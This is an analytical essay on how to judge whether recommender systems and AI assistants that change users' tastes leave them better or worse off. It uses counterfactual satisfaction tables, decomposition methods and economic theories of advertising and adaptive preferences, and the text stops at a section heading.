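# Counterfactual welfare tests for AI assistants and recommender systems that change their users' tastes

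## What changes when a technology changes someone's tastes?

Recommender systems choose which songs, videos or products to show people. AI assistants answer questions in conversation and produce text, images or music on request. People who use either for long enough may come to like different things. A counterfactual welfare test is a way to judge whether such a change has left someone better or worse off, by comparing how they fare now with how they would have fared if their tastes, or the things they receive, had been different. The idea draws on welfare economics, the philosophy of wellbeing and research on recommenders, but none of these fields has a settled version of it.

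Suppose a listener has spent years playing albums from start to finish, and her music service gradually replaces them with short, machine-generated tracks made for her. At first she puts up with them. After a year she prefers them, and when a friend plays her one of the old albums, she finds it slow. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) reports that two commercial services, Suno and Udio, already turn written prompts into polished songs with lyrics, and *PAG-Agent* (2026) is about generating whole albums for a particular listener. By the usual commercial measures the change in her listening is a success, since she listens more and complains less, but two years ago she would probably have called it a loss.

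### Goods, information, beliefs and tastes

Her listening could have changed for several reasons. The service certainly changed the goods on offer when it withdrew the albums, and that alone could explain what she plays, because someone who loves albums will still play short tracks if there is nothing else. The service may also have changed her information, for instance by labelling the tracks as machine-made or by leaving the label off. Information works through beliefs, which can be false. Tastes are what a person likes and how much, as distinct from what she believes about the goods. If she enjoys the tracks partly because she thinks they are the work of a young band whose career she is following, she is wrong about the goods, and her tastes may not have changed at all.

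A rough way to tell these changes apart is to undo them one at a time, first by making the albums available again and then by telling her what made the tracks. If she returns to the albums after the first step, the change in available goods explains her switch. If she returns after the second, her beliefs explain it. If she knows everything relevant, can get every album and still picks the tracks, her tastes have probably changed. She may instead have fallen into a routine that she hasn't bothered to review, which is harder to rule out.

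False beliefs are the easier case to judge, and economists have a precise model of it. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) describes a platform that offers a user one product at a time, at a price. Each product has a quality of 1 or 0, and the user's benefit is quality minus price. That formula never changes, so her tastes stay fixed, but she doesn't know which products are good. A bad product eventually reveals its quality, but some bad products are "glossy", meaning that their low quality is hidden for a while because they look attractive or their drawbacks appear late. Before AI, neither side knows which products are glossy. Afterwards, the platform knows which ones start out glossy because it has observed similar customers, and the user doesn't realise that the platform knows this.

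The platform charges what the user thinks the product is worth, so she expects to break even. But the platform's knowledge can leave her better or worse off. Suppose, for illustration, that a good product is worth 1 and a bad one nothing, that she gives a product an even chance of being good, and that half of all bad products and no good ones start out glossy. She pays 0.5. If the platform steers her away from glossy products, her chance of getting a good one rises to two-thirds, and she gains about 0.17 on average without noticing. If the platform steers her towards a glossy one, she pays 0.5 for something worth nothing.

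Whether the platform steers the user toward or away from glossy products depends on how long the gloss lasts. When it wears off quickly, the user soon finds out and stops paying, so the platform does better by avoiding glossy products, and she benefits from its knowledge. When the gloss lasts, every day without bad news raises her estimate of the product and the price she will accept. The platform then pushes glossy products, and she ends up worse off than before AI. A larger catalogue then hurts her further, because it gives the platform more glossy products to choose from. The journal version, *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025), reports the same three results.

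This argument depends heavily on the user's naivety. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a fully strategic user could read any surprising offer as a sign of manipulation, and that in one such equilibrium the platform could not use what it knows. But if the user is naive, she has clearly been harmed, because she wanted quality, paid for quality she did not get, and would agree if someone showed her the facts. The same test does not work for the listener whose tastes have changed, because she would still want the tracks after seeing all the facts.

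### How recommenders and assistants can shift tastes

A recommender learns from what people have done. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026), by engineers at the streaming service Yandex Music, describes one in unusual detail. On the company's smart speakers, music can start without the listener naming an artist, genre or mood. The system uses her history of plays, skips and likes, including the fraction of each track she played, to generate candidates for the next track and rank them by her likely response. Her latest actions reach an updated model within a median of 45 minutes. In a test on live traffic, Sona had 4.53% more active users, 6.30% more listening time and 11.42% more likes than its predecessor.

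Those are large gains for a mature product, but they would look the same whether Sona had found more of the music people already liked or had led them to like more of what it played. The engineers also write that familiar tracks reliably hold listening time, while discovering new favourites brings benefits over a longer period. A service therefore has some commercial reason to help form tastes, even if it doesn't want to manipulate anyone.

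Assistants learn more from people's approval than from plays and skips. In the usual method, people rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers that the second model scores highly. A rating records what the rater liked at the time, but not how she came to like it. So if last year's answers taught her to enjoy brisk, flattering replies, her ratings this year will favour more of them.

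Either kind of system might change tastes by at least three routes, of which exposure has the most data behind it. Psychologists call it the "mere exposure effect" when meeting a thing repeatedly is enough by itself to change how much people like it. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022), in *Discovery Dynamics*, looked for this effect among users of the streaming service Deezer and found that interest in a new song tends to rise over the first few plays, peak and then fall. *Ex2Vec* (2023) reports the same rise and fall for new albums but a steady decline for classic rock, which many listeners presumably knew already.

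This evidence is suggestive, but weaker than it looks. The studies measure whether people play a song again, which isn't quite the same as whether they like it. The first few plays of a new song may also change a listener's beliefs about it rather than her tastes, by teaching her what it is like. The absence of any rise for classic rock fits that explanation fairly well. The later fall also means that repetition doesn't reliably make people like things. A service that kept playing our listener the same forty tracks would probably make her tire of them.

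Of the ways tastes can change, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) stress habit most in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. They describe a loop in which preferences shape behaviour, which then creates new preferences. They add that people tend to prefer activities they find easy. After a year of two-minute tracks, the listener may be out of practice at following a forty-minute album, which may partly explain her distaste for it. Always asking an assistant for something to play could similarly reduce her appetite for browsing. Franklin and colleagues build this framework from earlier psychology and do not measure the effect of any particular recommender. Facebook Research (2021) modelled a related process, in which users drift towards recommended items that already suit them and away from those that do not. The model assumes this drift, so it is not evidence that the drift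 occurs.

Framing is the way options are presented to someone making a choice, including their order, the default and the words used to describe them. A recommender frames mostly through order and defaults, while an assistant can also use language. If it describes the tracks as "fresh" and the albums as "long" every time the listener asks for something to cook to, she may start to judge all music by how well it fits a gap in her day. Whether a few such exchanges change her tastes or only affect tonight's choice is an empirical question, since framing can have a large effect on what she picks tonight without changing what she likes next month.

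### Three accounts of wellbeing

If her tastes really have changed, whether she is better off depends partly on what wellbeing is, and philosophers give three main kinds of answer to that question.

On a preference account, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The listener now wants tracks and gets them, but she used to want albums, and the account alone doesn't determine which preferences count. Many versions count only the preferences she would have if she were well informed and had time to reflect. This helps with preferences based on false beliefs, but it helps less here, since she may have reflected at length and still prefer tracks.

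On an experience account, a person's welfare depends only on how her life feels to her, through feelings such as pleasure, absorption, boredom and irritation. A change of tastes is good for her if it makes her life feel better overall, whatever she would have thought of the change beforehand.

On an objective account, some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. The standard examples are knowledge, friendship and achievement. Someone who holds this view might say that the listener has lost a kind of sustained attention, or an understanding of music, that was worth having even if she never misses it. Recommender researchers have occasionally aimed to promote such goods. *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 2* (2009) proposed systems that would serve eudaimonia, the Greek ideal of a flourishing life, through deep engagement with the world. It also described a hypothetical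 system that supplies what a person needs before she feels the need, which may trouble a reader who already worries about the music service.

### Why choices and ratings cannot settle the matter

Economists have long tried to avoid these disputes by inferring preferences from choices, a method known as revealed preference. A recommender that learns from clicks and plays uses a version of it. The method has problems even when tastes don't change. *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* (2025) notes that behavioural signals vary with context and with how recent they are. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) observes that two people who visit the same places may weigh the burden of the trip against the pleasure of the visit differently. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that, without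 normative assumptions, an observer cannot infer both what a person wants and how rationally she pursues it from her behaviour. If the listener plays tracks all evening, the log is consistent both with her loving them and with her being too tired to look for anything else.

More data and better assumptions could ease these troubles, but changing tastes raise a problem that more data of the same kind would not solve. The listener used to choose albums over tracks and now chooses tracks over albums. Her choices in each period show how she ranked the goods by her tastes at the time, but not how to rank the tastes themselves. Even with a perfect record of both periods, an analyst would know what she preferred and when, but not whether the change was good for her.

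Her satisfaction ratings can't show why her satisfaction changed. Suppose she rated her evenings of music 6 out of 10 with the albums and rates them 8 now. Perhaps the tracks are so good that she would have given them an 8 even with her old tastes. Or perhaps she would once have hated them but has come to like whatever the service makes. She may also have stopped wanting albums because she could not have them, which philosophers call an adaptive preference. The ratings would be the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, someone has to ask how much the same music would satisfy her under her old tastes and under her new ones, which logs of plays and ratings don't record.

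Researchers seldom reach this problem because they seldom measure welfare. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 studies, counting generative assistants as recommenders. It sorted the findings under nine outcomes, which include diversity, polarisation, radicalisation and volume of use, but not wellbeing.

### Do recommenders have a coherent justification?

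Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, think the problem lies in the foundations of recommender research. Researchers commonly say that a recommender estimates what users prefer and uses the estimate to recommend items that are good for them. This justifies recommenders by their benefit to users, measured by whether users' preferences are satisfied. The justification works only if choices reveal preferences of the kind that matters for welfare. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare relate, and that most of its research refers vaguely to old economic theories that later work in behavioural science and philosophy has contradicted. They argue that researchers have not justified the claim that recommenders make people better off, and they sketch an interdisciplinary research programme that might justify it. They do not conclude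 that recommenders make people worse off.

A defender could answer that this asks too much, since a good librarian has no theory of welfare either. Choices are fallible evidence of what people like, but a system that relies on them can still do much better than picking at random. This seems right when a person's tastes are taken as given, which probably covers most of what recommenders do on an ordinary day. It doesn't cover the listener, whose tastes changed.

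The defender could also point to work that does take welfare seriously. *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* (2022) replaces the pursuit of clicks with an explicit welfare objective, using prices and a standard theory of choice. Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues, in *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems*, used an experiment that randomised film prices and on-screen positions to study whether a firm's choice of recommender might hurt its customers. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* would have a recommender estimate the user's net benefit before it makes a suggestion, and hold back or play safe when the benefit is doubtful. These exceptions do not refute Khosrowi and Beck, who write of "most" research, but they do suggest that the field can narrow the gap. They leave open which of the listener's two sets of tastes, old or new, an estimate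 of net benefit should use.

The defender could instead give up the claim about welfare and appeal to respect for choice: adults may listen to what they like, and a firm that supplies it doesn't need a theory of the good life to justify doing so. This reply has some force, especially since a change of tastes need not be bad. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that algorithmic filtering can influence who people are as well as what they do. Such influence can be good or bad, and a lucky recommendation can lead someone to a favourite composer. But the reply abandons the justification that Khosrowi and Beck set out to examine. It is also weakest in the case of the music service, because the service withdrew the albums, supplied the tracks and helped form the preference that it now proposes to respect.

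## What does comparing satisfaction with the same goods show?

The listener's ratings cover evenings of albums when she loved albums and evenings of tracks now that she loves tracks. Judging what happened to her tastes also requires knowing how much the tracks would satisfy her if she still had her old tastes, and how much the albums would satisfy her now.

Let x0 be the albums, x1 the tracks, θ0 (theta) her old tastes and θ1 her new ones. S(x, θ) is how well goods x satisfy tastes θ. Her beliefs stay the same throughout, so a false story about a young band can't change the score. Suppose her evenings used to rate 6 out of 10 and now rate 7, and that the two missing figures are 4 and 3.

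| | Old tastes (θ0) | New tastes (θ1) |
|---|---|---|
| Albums (x0) | 6 | 3 |
| Tracks (x1) | 4 | 7 |

Functions like S already exist. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) models people who adopt "worldviews" that shape how they judge their experiences, and its utility function can score a new action by an old worldview. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes both a user's tastes and an item of content as lists of numbers. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives the item's value to that user.

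Only the 6 and the 7 describe periods the listener has lived through. The 4 and the 3 are counterfactual. She briefly experienced something like the 4 in the first weeks, when she merely put up with the tracks, and something like the 3 on the evening when her friend played the album. But her tastes may already have been changing in those first weeks, and one slow album is limited evidence of how satisfied she would be with a year of them.

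### Two ways to split one point

The same-goods test holds the goods fixed and asks whether satisfaction is higher under the new tastes than under the old. In the table, that means reading across a row. The same-tastes test holds the tastes fixed and asks whether the new goods satisfy them better than the old goods did, which means reading down a column. (Neither name is standard.)

Her satisfaction rose by one point in total. To find out how much of that came from the goods and how much from her tastes, change one of them and then the other. If the goods change first, she passes through the cell with the 4:

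S(x1, θ1) − S(x0, θ0) = [S(x1, θ0) − S(x0, θ0)] + [S(x1, θ1) − S(x1, θ0)]

The goods effect is 4 − 6 = −2 and the taste effect is 7 − 4 = +3. If her tastes change first, she passes through the cell with the 3 instead:

S(x1, θ1) − S(x0, θ0) = [S(x0, θ1) − S(x0, θ0)] + [S(x1, θ1) − S(x0, θ1)]

Now the taste effect is 3 − 6 = −3 and the goods effect is 7 − 3 = +4. Both calculations total +1, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either. So the same-goods test gives opposite results for the same change of tastes, which lowered her satisfaction by three points with the albums held fixed and raised it by three with the tracks held fixed.

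The two taste effects differ by 6, and so do the two goods effects. That difference is the interaction term:

S(x1, θ1) − S(x1, θ0) − S(x0, θ1) + S(x0, θ0) = 7 − 4 − 3 + 6 = 6

The interaction is the part of the change in satisfaction that arises only when new goods and new tastes are combined. Jann's "threefold" decomposition reports such a term separately when comparing two groups. For the listener, the goods effect at the old tastes (−2), the taste effect at the old goods (−3) and the interaction (+6) add up to a gain of 1. Replacing the albums alone would have made her less satisfied, as would changing her tastes alone, so her whole gain comes from the match between the new albums and her new tastes.

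The interaction term can also be negative. *Prudence for Changing Selves* considers someone who knows that she will prefer being single if she marries, and being married if she stays single. If satisfaction follows preference, the new life and the new tastes together leave her worse off than the sum of their separate effects.

### Why averaging doesn't help

Statisticians have long known that such splits depend on the starting point. The standard method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, divides a gap between two groups into a part due to differences in their characteristics and a part due to differences in how those characteristics affect outcomes. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, asked whether the choice of reference group could change the conclusion as well as the number. In one set of intensive-care patients, the men's death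 rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than the women's. Differences in the patients' condition at admission added 2.1 points to the men's death rate when women were the reference group but subtracted 0.7 points when men were, although the second figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Ordinary linear regression reversed at least one sign in 27 of 139 subsets of the data, but only 2 of those reversals were significant at the 5% level. A pretrained transformer produced reversals in 76 of the subsets, 19 of them significant. So a more flexible model of the listener's tastes wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

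Quintero and colleagues recommend reporting the answers in both directions instead of averaging them, because an average hides that the components have opposite signs. For the listener, the average taste effect is zero and the average goods effect is +1, which would credit her entire gain to better music. That seems badly wrong, because the tracks would have lowered her satisfaction if her tastes had not changed.

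In their hospital example, they could not say whether the two directions of comparison were useful for different practical questions, but in the listener's case the two directions are. The −3 matters if she might get albums again, perhaps because she cancels her subscription and goes back to her old records, which she would now enjoy half as much. The +3 matters if she will get only tracks, since she is then better off liking them. She can reasonably be glad of that, but the service has little claim to credit because it withdrew the albums itself. This problem of joint supply needs separate treatment.

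The same-tastes test also gives opposite results depending on which tastes are used. The tracks are worse than the albums by her old tastes (4 against 6) but better by her new ones (7 against 3). Economists have still found this test easier to defend, because it never compares satisfaction across two sets of tastes. Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, used it to judge advertising that changes what consumers want. Goddard (1996), in *Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, explains that they thought welfare couldn't be measured from two demand curves that came from different utility functions, so they counted only advertising's effect on prices.

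That leaves out any direct effect of the advertising on consumers. Goddard discusses a study of Australian meat advertising by Alston, Chalfant and Piggott, who held utility constant but included the direct effect. They estimated consumers' losses at more than ten times what Dixit and Norman's method gave, enough to turn a net benefit to society into a net loss. Fisher and McGowan's 1979 comment on Dixit and Norman's article, also titled *Advertising and Welfare*, had already objected to judging welfare by only one fixed set of tastes.

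### Do the counterfactual cells matter?

Some philosophers would ignore the 4 and the 3. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, discusses a similar table that Krister Bykvist made for an example of Thomas Nagel's. A young person loves adventure (10) and dislikes the quiet life (−5). When she is old, she dislikes adventure (−3) and loves the quiet life (7). She lives adventurously in youth and quietly in old age. Bykvist holds that only the 10 and the 7 count toward how well off she is at each time, a view he calls diagonalism because those numbers lie on the table's diagonal. On this view, the listener was at 6 and is now at 7.

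Moreno rejects diagonalism as a general rule, and her reason helps clarify what the figures in the listener's table mean. The young person's −5 could mean that she would dislike a quiet life if she had to live it now, or that she minds now that she will live quietly later. Moreno thinks the second attitude is real dissatisfaction and should count towards how well off the young person is. The first is merely counterfactual, and Moreno agrees that only the diagonal figures matter when the disagreement between young and old is entirely of that kind.

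The listener's 4 is counterfactual in this sense. It measures how well the tracks would satisfy her old tastes. It doesn't include any dread she may have felt at the thought of giving up albums, so anyone who wanted to count that dread would have to add it separately.

This concedes a good deal to diagonalism, but the counterfactual cells are still useful because they show what the change in her tastes contributed. Similarly, a doctor who wants to know whether a drug worked has to ask how the patient would have done without it, even though the patient's untreated health is not part of her actual health. Nagel's example also shows that opposite verdicts don't necessarily mean anything sinister has happened. The taste effect there is −13 with adventure held fixed and +12 with the quiet life held fixed, but the person has simply grown old and arranged her life accordingly.

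*Prudence for Changing Selves* raises a harder objection, arguing that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant to what you prudentially ought to do. If that is right, the counterfactual cells may still help to judge the music service, but they have no bearing on whether the listener should subscribe. In the model of Bernheim and colleagues, they can matter to that decision. A person choosing a new worldview puts a weight λ on her current worldview and 1 − λ on the one she would adopt, and judges her future action by both. With the listener's numbers, moving to the tracks scores 7(1 − λ) + 4λ, or 7 − 3λ, while staying with the albums scores 6. She should switch only if λ is below one-third. Her choice therefore depends on the 4 but not on the 3.

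### One basket or every good

The same-goods test comes in a weak and a strong form. The weak form checks whether S(x, θ1) is greater than S(x, θ0) for a single basket of goods x. It is easy to run but also easy to rig, because the result can depend on who picks the basket. Suppose a basket mixes albums and tracks, and satisfaction with the mixture is the average of satisfaction with its parts. If a share p of the basket is tracks, the taste effect is −3 + 6p. Her new tastes then give her less satisfaction than her old ones when albums fill more than half the basket, and more when tracks do.

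In a sharper example, Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximise engagement over many steps and another to maximise it one step at a time, then added up the value of the items that simulated users chose. The long-horizon recommender's items had a total value of 7.49 under the tastes it had induced, but −0.08 under the users' initial tastes. For the short-horizon recommender, the figures were 5.71 and 1.99. Under a weak same-goods test that used each recommender's own items, the taste effect would therefore be +7.57 for the long-horizon recommender and +3.72 for the other, so the one that had changed users' tastes more would score higher.

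Carroll and colleagues treat the same gap as a distance from tastes they consider safer, and a large gap as grounds for investigation. When they penalised the long-horizon recommender for this gap during training, its items were worth 5.28 under the induced tastes and 6.21 under the initial ones. They built the simulation so that a recommender would gain by shifting tastes, so the figures are little evidence of how often this happens to real people. They do show that the weak form can go completely wrong when the system being tested supplies the basket.

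The strong form requires the new tastes to give at least as much satisfaction as the old with every good in a stated set, that is, S(x, θ1) ≥ S(x, θ0) for every x in the set. If the set contains both albums and tracks, the listener's change to her new tastes fails this test. A change back to her old tastes would also fail, because her satisfaction with the tracks would drop from 7 to 4. The strong form therefore doesn't rank her two sets of tastes. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, similarly accept that their theory of choice leaves some options unranked. Roughly, they say that a person unambiguously chooses one option over another only if she never picks the other when the first is available.

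Adding goods to the set can make the test harder to pass, but never easier. A set containing only tracks is therefore far too lenient. A set containing everything anyone could ever hear is too strict, because almost any change of tastes makes a person enjoy something less. Someone who learns to hear when a singer is flat, for example, will enjoy some family parties less. A sensible set is somewhere in between, perhaps the music that she could already get and the music that she is likely to come across elsewhere. There is no formula for choosing the set, but a tester can at least state it before seeing the results and not let the firm whose product is being tested choose it.

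### The music teacher

A good music teacher passes this test easily. Suppose a pupil's enjoyment of pop songs is 6 and her enjoyment of string quartets is 2. After a year of lessons, her enjoyment of the songs is still 6, but her enjoyment of the quartets has risen to 7. She enjoys both kinds of music at least as much as before, so her new tastes pass the strong form of the test for that set. Other people wrote and play all of the music, and the teacher can't improve the result by changing what is on offer.

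The interaction term here is 7 − 2 − 6 + 6 = 5, almost as large as the listener's. A large interaction therefore doesn't show that something has gone wrong. Unlike the listener, the pupil came to enjoy the quartets without losing her enjoyment of the songs. If lessons had lowered her satisfaction with pop from 6 to 3, she would fail the same test, and her teacher would bear some responsibility.

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, would deny that her tastes changed. In their model, people want music appreciation, which they produce from listening time and "music capital", a stock of skill and experience. Listening builds up the stock, so a later hour of music yields more appreciation than an early one. They call this a beneficial addiction. In a harmful addiction, consumption runs down the relevant stock, so a heroin user may take more of the drug while getting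 less euphoria from it.

On Stigler and Becker's description, the pupil gained capital, and the listener perhaps let her capital for albums decay while she built up capital for tracks. They defend the assumption that tastes are fixed by pointing to how much it explains, and admit that nobody can prove it directly. The same-goods test would give the same four figures if θ stood for skill instead of taste, and albums would still satisfy the listener less than before.

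The test doesn't take into account whether the pupil wanted her tastes to change. *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) describes people who set out to appreciate classical music before they can fully see its value, knowing that their present appreciation is defective. A review of Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* in The Philosophers' Magazine gives the example of a student who works to stay awake at symphonies because she wants to come to enjoy them. Our pupil may have wanted her new tastes in this way, but nobody asked the listener whether they wanted theirs. If a radio station had given the pupil the same tastes without her noticing, the test would give the same result.

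### What the test assumes

Each comparison across a row is valid only if a 7 under the new tastes represents more satisfaction than a 4 under the old. If the listener has merely become a more generous rater, the higher number is little evidence of greater satisfaction. The interaction term adds and subtracts differences, so it also requires a point to represent the same amount of satisfaction in all four cells. Whether anyone can establish such comparisons is a large, separate question.

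The goods also have to be the same, which is easy to arrange for a recording and much harder for a personalised service. If a listener had kept her old tastes, the service would have made different tracks for her, so a tester has to compare satisfaction with the tracks it actually made. With an assistant, the tester would have to use the actual replies, even though someone with different tastes might never have asked the questions that led to them.

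Satisfaction with a good can also depend on what surrounds it. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003) contrasts the view that advertising changes tastes with the view that tastes are stable and advertising complements the product, for instance by making it more prestigious to own. If the listener enjoys the tracks more because the service has made them fashionable, then on the complementary view their being fashionable is part of the good she receives. A test that compared her satisfaction with the tracks before and after they became fashionable would therefore not hold the goods fixed, as it is meant to.

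The test also requires her baseline tastes, meaning those she would have had without the system. Using her old tastes as the baseline assumes that they would not have changed without it, but people do change over two years. The choice of baseline can change the result even in a simulation. When Carroll and colleagues replaced users' initial tastes with the tastes they would have developed under a recommender that picked at random, the value of the long-horizon recommender's items fell from −0.08 to −1.09.

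Finally, the result is evidence about whether a person is better off only if satisfaction tracks wellbeing. Someone who holds an objective account of wellbeing could accept all four of the listener's figures and still think they measure the wrong thing.

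## Should the old tastes or the new ones be the judge?

Several economists have tried to use only the same-tastes test, because it never compares satisfaction across two sets of tastes. They then have to choose which tastes to use, and in the listener's case that choice determines the result.

### Advertising that fails by both sets of tastes

In the 1920s, as Bagwell recounts, the economist Braithwaite judged a monopolist's advertising by the tastes consumers had before they saw it. She showed that consumers lose whenever the price rises or stays the same, because they buy extra units that their old tastes would not have valued at the price. Dixit and Norman also counted the firm's profit, and did the calculation first with the old tastes and then with the tastes the advertising had produced. They found that the firm advertises too much by either standard.

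Suppose, for example, that a coffee drinker can buy from only one roaster, which spends 2 on each kilo it supplies. Once she has q kilos, a little more is worth 10 − q per kilo to her, so at a price of p she buys 10 − p kilos. The roaster makes the most profit by charging 6. She then buys 4 kilos, and its profit is 16. An advertising campaign then makes her like coffee more, so that a little more is worth 12 − q per kilo to her. The roaster's best price is now 7, she buys 5 kilos, and its profit is 25 before paying for the campaign.

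Her surplus is what the coffee is worth to her minus what she pays for it. Each purchase has a surplus by each set of tastes:

| | Old tastes | New tastes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kilos at a price of 6 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 kilos at a price of 7 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

She loses 5.5 by her old tastes, because she pays 4 more for the coffee she was already buying and overpays by 1.5 for the fifth kilo. She loses 3.5 by her new tastes, because she still pays the extra 4 but gains 0.5 on the fifth kilo. The roaster earns 9 more, so before the cost of the campaign the two together gain 3.5 by her old tastes and 5.5 by her new ones.

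The roaster will run any campaign that costs less than 9. If it costs 7, the roaster makes money, but the roaster and the drinker together lose 3.5 judged by her old tastes and 1.5 judged by her new ones. The roaster's incentive is too strong mainly because its income includes the 4 that the drinker pays for coffee she was already buying, which only moves money from her to the roaster.

Dixit and Norman's general result concerns small changes. A firm advertising at its most profitable level loses almost no profit by cutting back slightly, and the resulting lower price helps its customers. Society would therefore gain from a little less advertising, whether judged by the old tastes or the new. If the campaign were a tenth as strong, raising the value of coffee by 0.2 instead of 2, the joint gain before costs would be 0.395 by the old tastes and 0.415 by the new. The roaster's own gain would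 be 0.81, about twice either figure.

The two standards differ by 2 for the strong campaign but by only 0.02 for the weak one. This difference is the interaction term from the previous section, and in this example it shrinks with the square of the change in tastes. Dixit and Norman could avoid choosing between old and new tastes because the choice matters little when tastes change only slightly. But if the strong campaign cost 4, it would fail by the old tastes and pass by the new. For the listener, the interaction is 6, and the two standards give opposite results.

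The argument also assumes that advertising raises the price, but Bagwell finds only mixed evidence for this in markets with several firms. Even when the price falls, firms that advertise to take customers from one another may spend too much on it.

### Does the advertising itself make coffee better?

Dixit and Norman's calculation leaves out the fact that the original 4 kilos in the table are worth 8 more to the drinker after the campaign than before. Fisher and McGowan thought this a serious omission. They objected that Dixit and Norman had overstated their results by ignoring the possibility that advertising itself contributes to consumers' satisfaction, according to Alston, Chalfant and Piggott's (1997) paper on meat advertising. A drinker might, for instance, enjoy the prestige of a famous brand.

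If the extra enjoyment is real, her surplus rises by 4.5, from 8 to 12.5, despite the higher price. The roaster's earnings rise by 9, so their joint gain before costs is 13.5. A campaign costing 10 would therefore benefit the two of them overall, but the roaster would not run it because it would lose money. So the same prices and sales that implied too much advertising before could now be consistent with too little. More generally, Bagwell derives that a monopolist that counts only its own profit advertises too little if the advertising doesn't raise the price, and sometimes even if it does.

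Dixit and Norman replied, as Alston, Chalfant and Piggott quote them, that the issue is "whether advertising is itself an object of preferences" or only shifts preferences over other goods. Dixit and Norman suspected that some people would "plump for" the first view once they saw what the second implied. They were probably right about some of their critics, but that doesn't show which view is correct.

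Sales figures can't show it either. They show that the drinker now values coffee more relative to other things, which could be because coffee has become more enjoyable or because tea has become less so. Alston, Chalfant and Piggott estimate the direct effect of advertising from demand for several meats at once, partly because a household on a fixed budget can only buy more of one thing by buying less of another. But they have to assume that advertising does not rescale the satisfaction people get from everything they buy, since demand data could not show this.

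Shapiro (1980) accepted the new tastes as the standard but found a different fault in Dixit and Norman's calculation. It assumes that the coffee sold before the campaign was already divided among drinkers in the best way, judged by the new tastes. This is harmless with one drinker but generally false with more. Suppose that two drinkers each buy 4 kilos at 6, and that the campaign raises the value of coffee by 4 for one of them and does not affect the other. The roaster again charges 7 and sells 10 kilos in all, as if the campaign had raised the value by 2 for both. Calculating from those totals would put the drinkers' joint loss at 7, but the actual loss is 3, because the keener drinker now gets 7 of the 10 kilos.

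This error is not always negligible when a campaign is small. If the campaign changes a few people a great deal and leaves most people alone, the error and the other gains and losses all shrink in proportion to the number of people changed, so the error stays just as large relative to the rest. A service that personalises what it offers seems likely to produce this pattern.

### Becker and Murphy's single set of tastes

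Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, assume that underlying tastes stay fixed, so in their view there are no old and new tastes to choose between. They treat an advertisement and the product it promotes as complements, meaning that each makes people want the other more. In Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, Murphy compares them to films and popcorn. Going to the cinema makes people want popcorn, but nobody says it has changed their tastes.

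If tastes are stable, the ordinary economic test applies. An advertisement is a good if people would pay for it and a bad if they would have to be paid to accept it. Becker and Murphy think that radio and television advertisements tend to make their audience worse off, and that the programmes are there to compensate people for watching or listening to them. An advertisement that provokes envy or guilt can still sell the product, just as a divorce can make someone drink more without being good for him.

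Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, concludes that most of what people think of as advertising is a bad by Becker and Murphy's own test. He also points out that an advertisement can complement a product by making people discontented with what they already own, or by making rival products seem worse. If the roaster's campaign worked by making tea seem dull, the drinker's greater willingness to pay for coffee would not be evidence of a benefit.

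An analyst applying the theory to the listener would treat her year of exposure to the tracks as something she consumed alongside them, and ask what she would pay to have or avoid it. But her answer probably depends on when she is asked. Before her tastes changed, she might have paid to avoid the exposure, and now she might pay to keep its results. A well-informed person with stable tastes should give the same answer both times.

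Becker and Murphy could reply that her new answer comes from the stock of listening experience she has built up, like the music capital in Stigler and Becker's model. Even if they are right, someone would still have to say whether she is better off with her present stock than with her old one, which is just as hard as deciding between two sets of tastes.

### Improvement one step at a time

In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) compares judging an economy by tastes that the economy shapes to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks the rod could still be useful to someone who knew how its length changed. So he follows a person's tastes as they change instead of choosing between the old tastes and the new.

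His basic idea is the improvement sequence, a series of changes in which the person prefers each new set of goods to the one before, judged by the tastes she holds at the time. In his simplest model, her tastes adjust fully to the new goods before the next change. She never has to compare satisfaction under two sets of tastes.

This can settle some cases in which the old and new tastes disagree. Suppose she would refuse to go straight from A to B but, once used to B, would also refuse to go straight back. There may still be a series of small improvements that leads from A to B, and none that leads from B to A. Von Weizsäcker would then say that B is, in a certain sense, better than A.

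The method fails if a sequence of improvements can lead back to its starting point, because the starting point would then be better than itself. Whether this can happen depends on how tastes respond to consumption. Tastes are adaptive in von Weizsäcker's sense if, whenever a person accustomed to x prefers y to x, she still prefers y to x once she is accustomed to y. For example, if someone with adaptive tastes lives in Berlin and would rather live in Paris, she will still prefer Paris after moving there. Fixed tastes count as adaptive because they don't change with consumption.

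Von Weizsäcker's condition is broader than what philosophers call adaptive preference, because it also covers someone who grows fonder of a city by living in it.

### How improvements can go round in a circle

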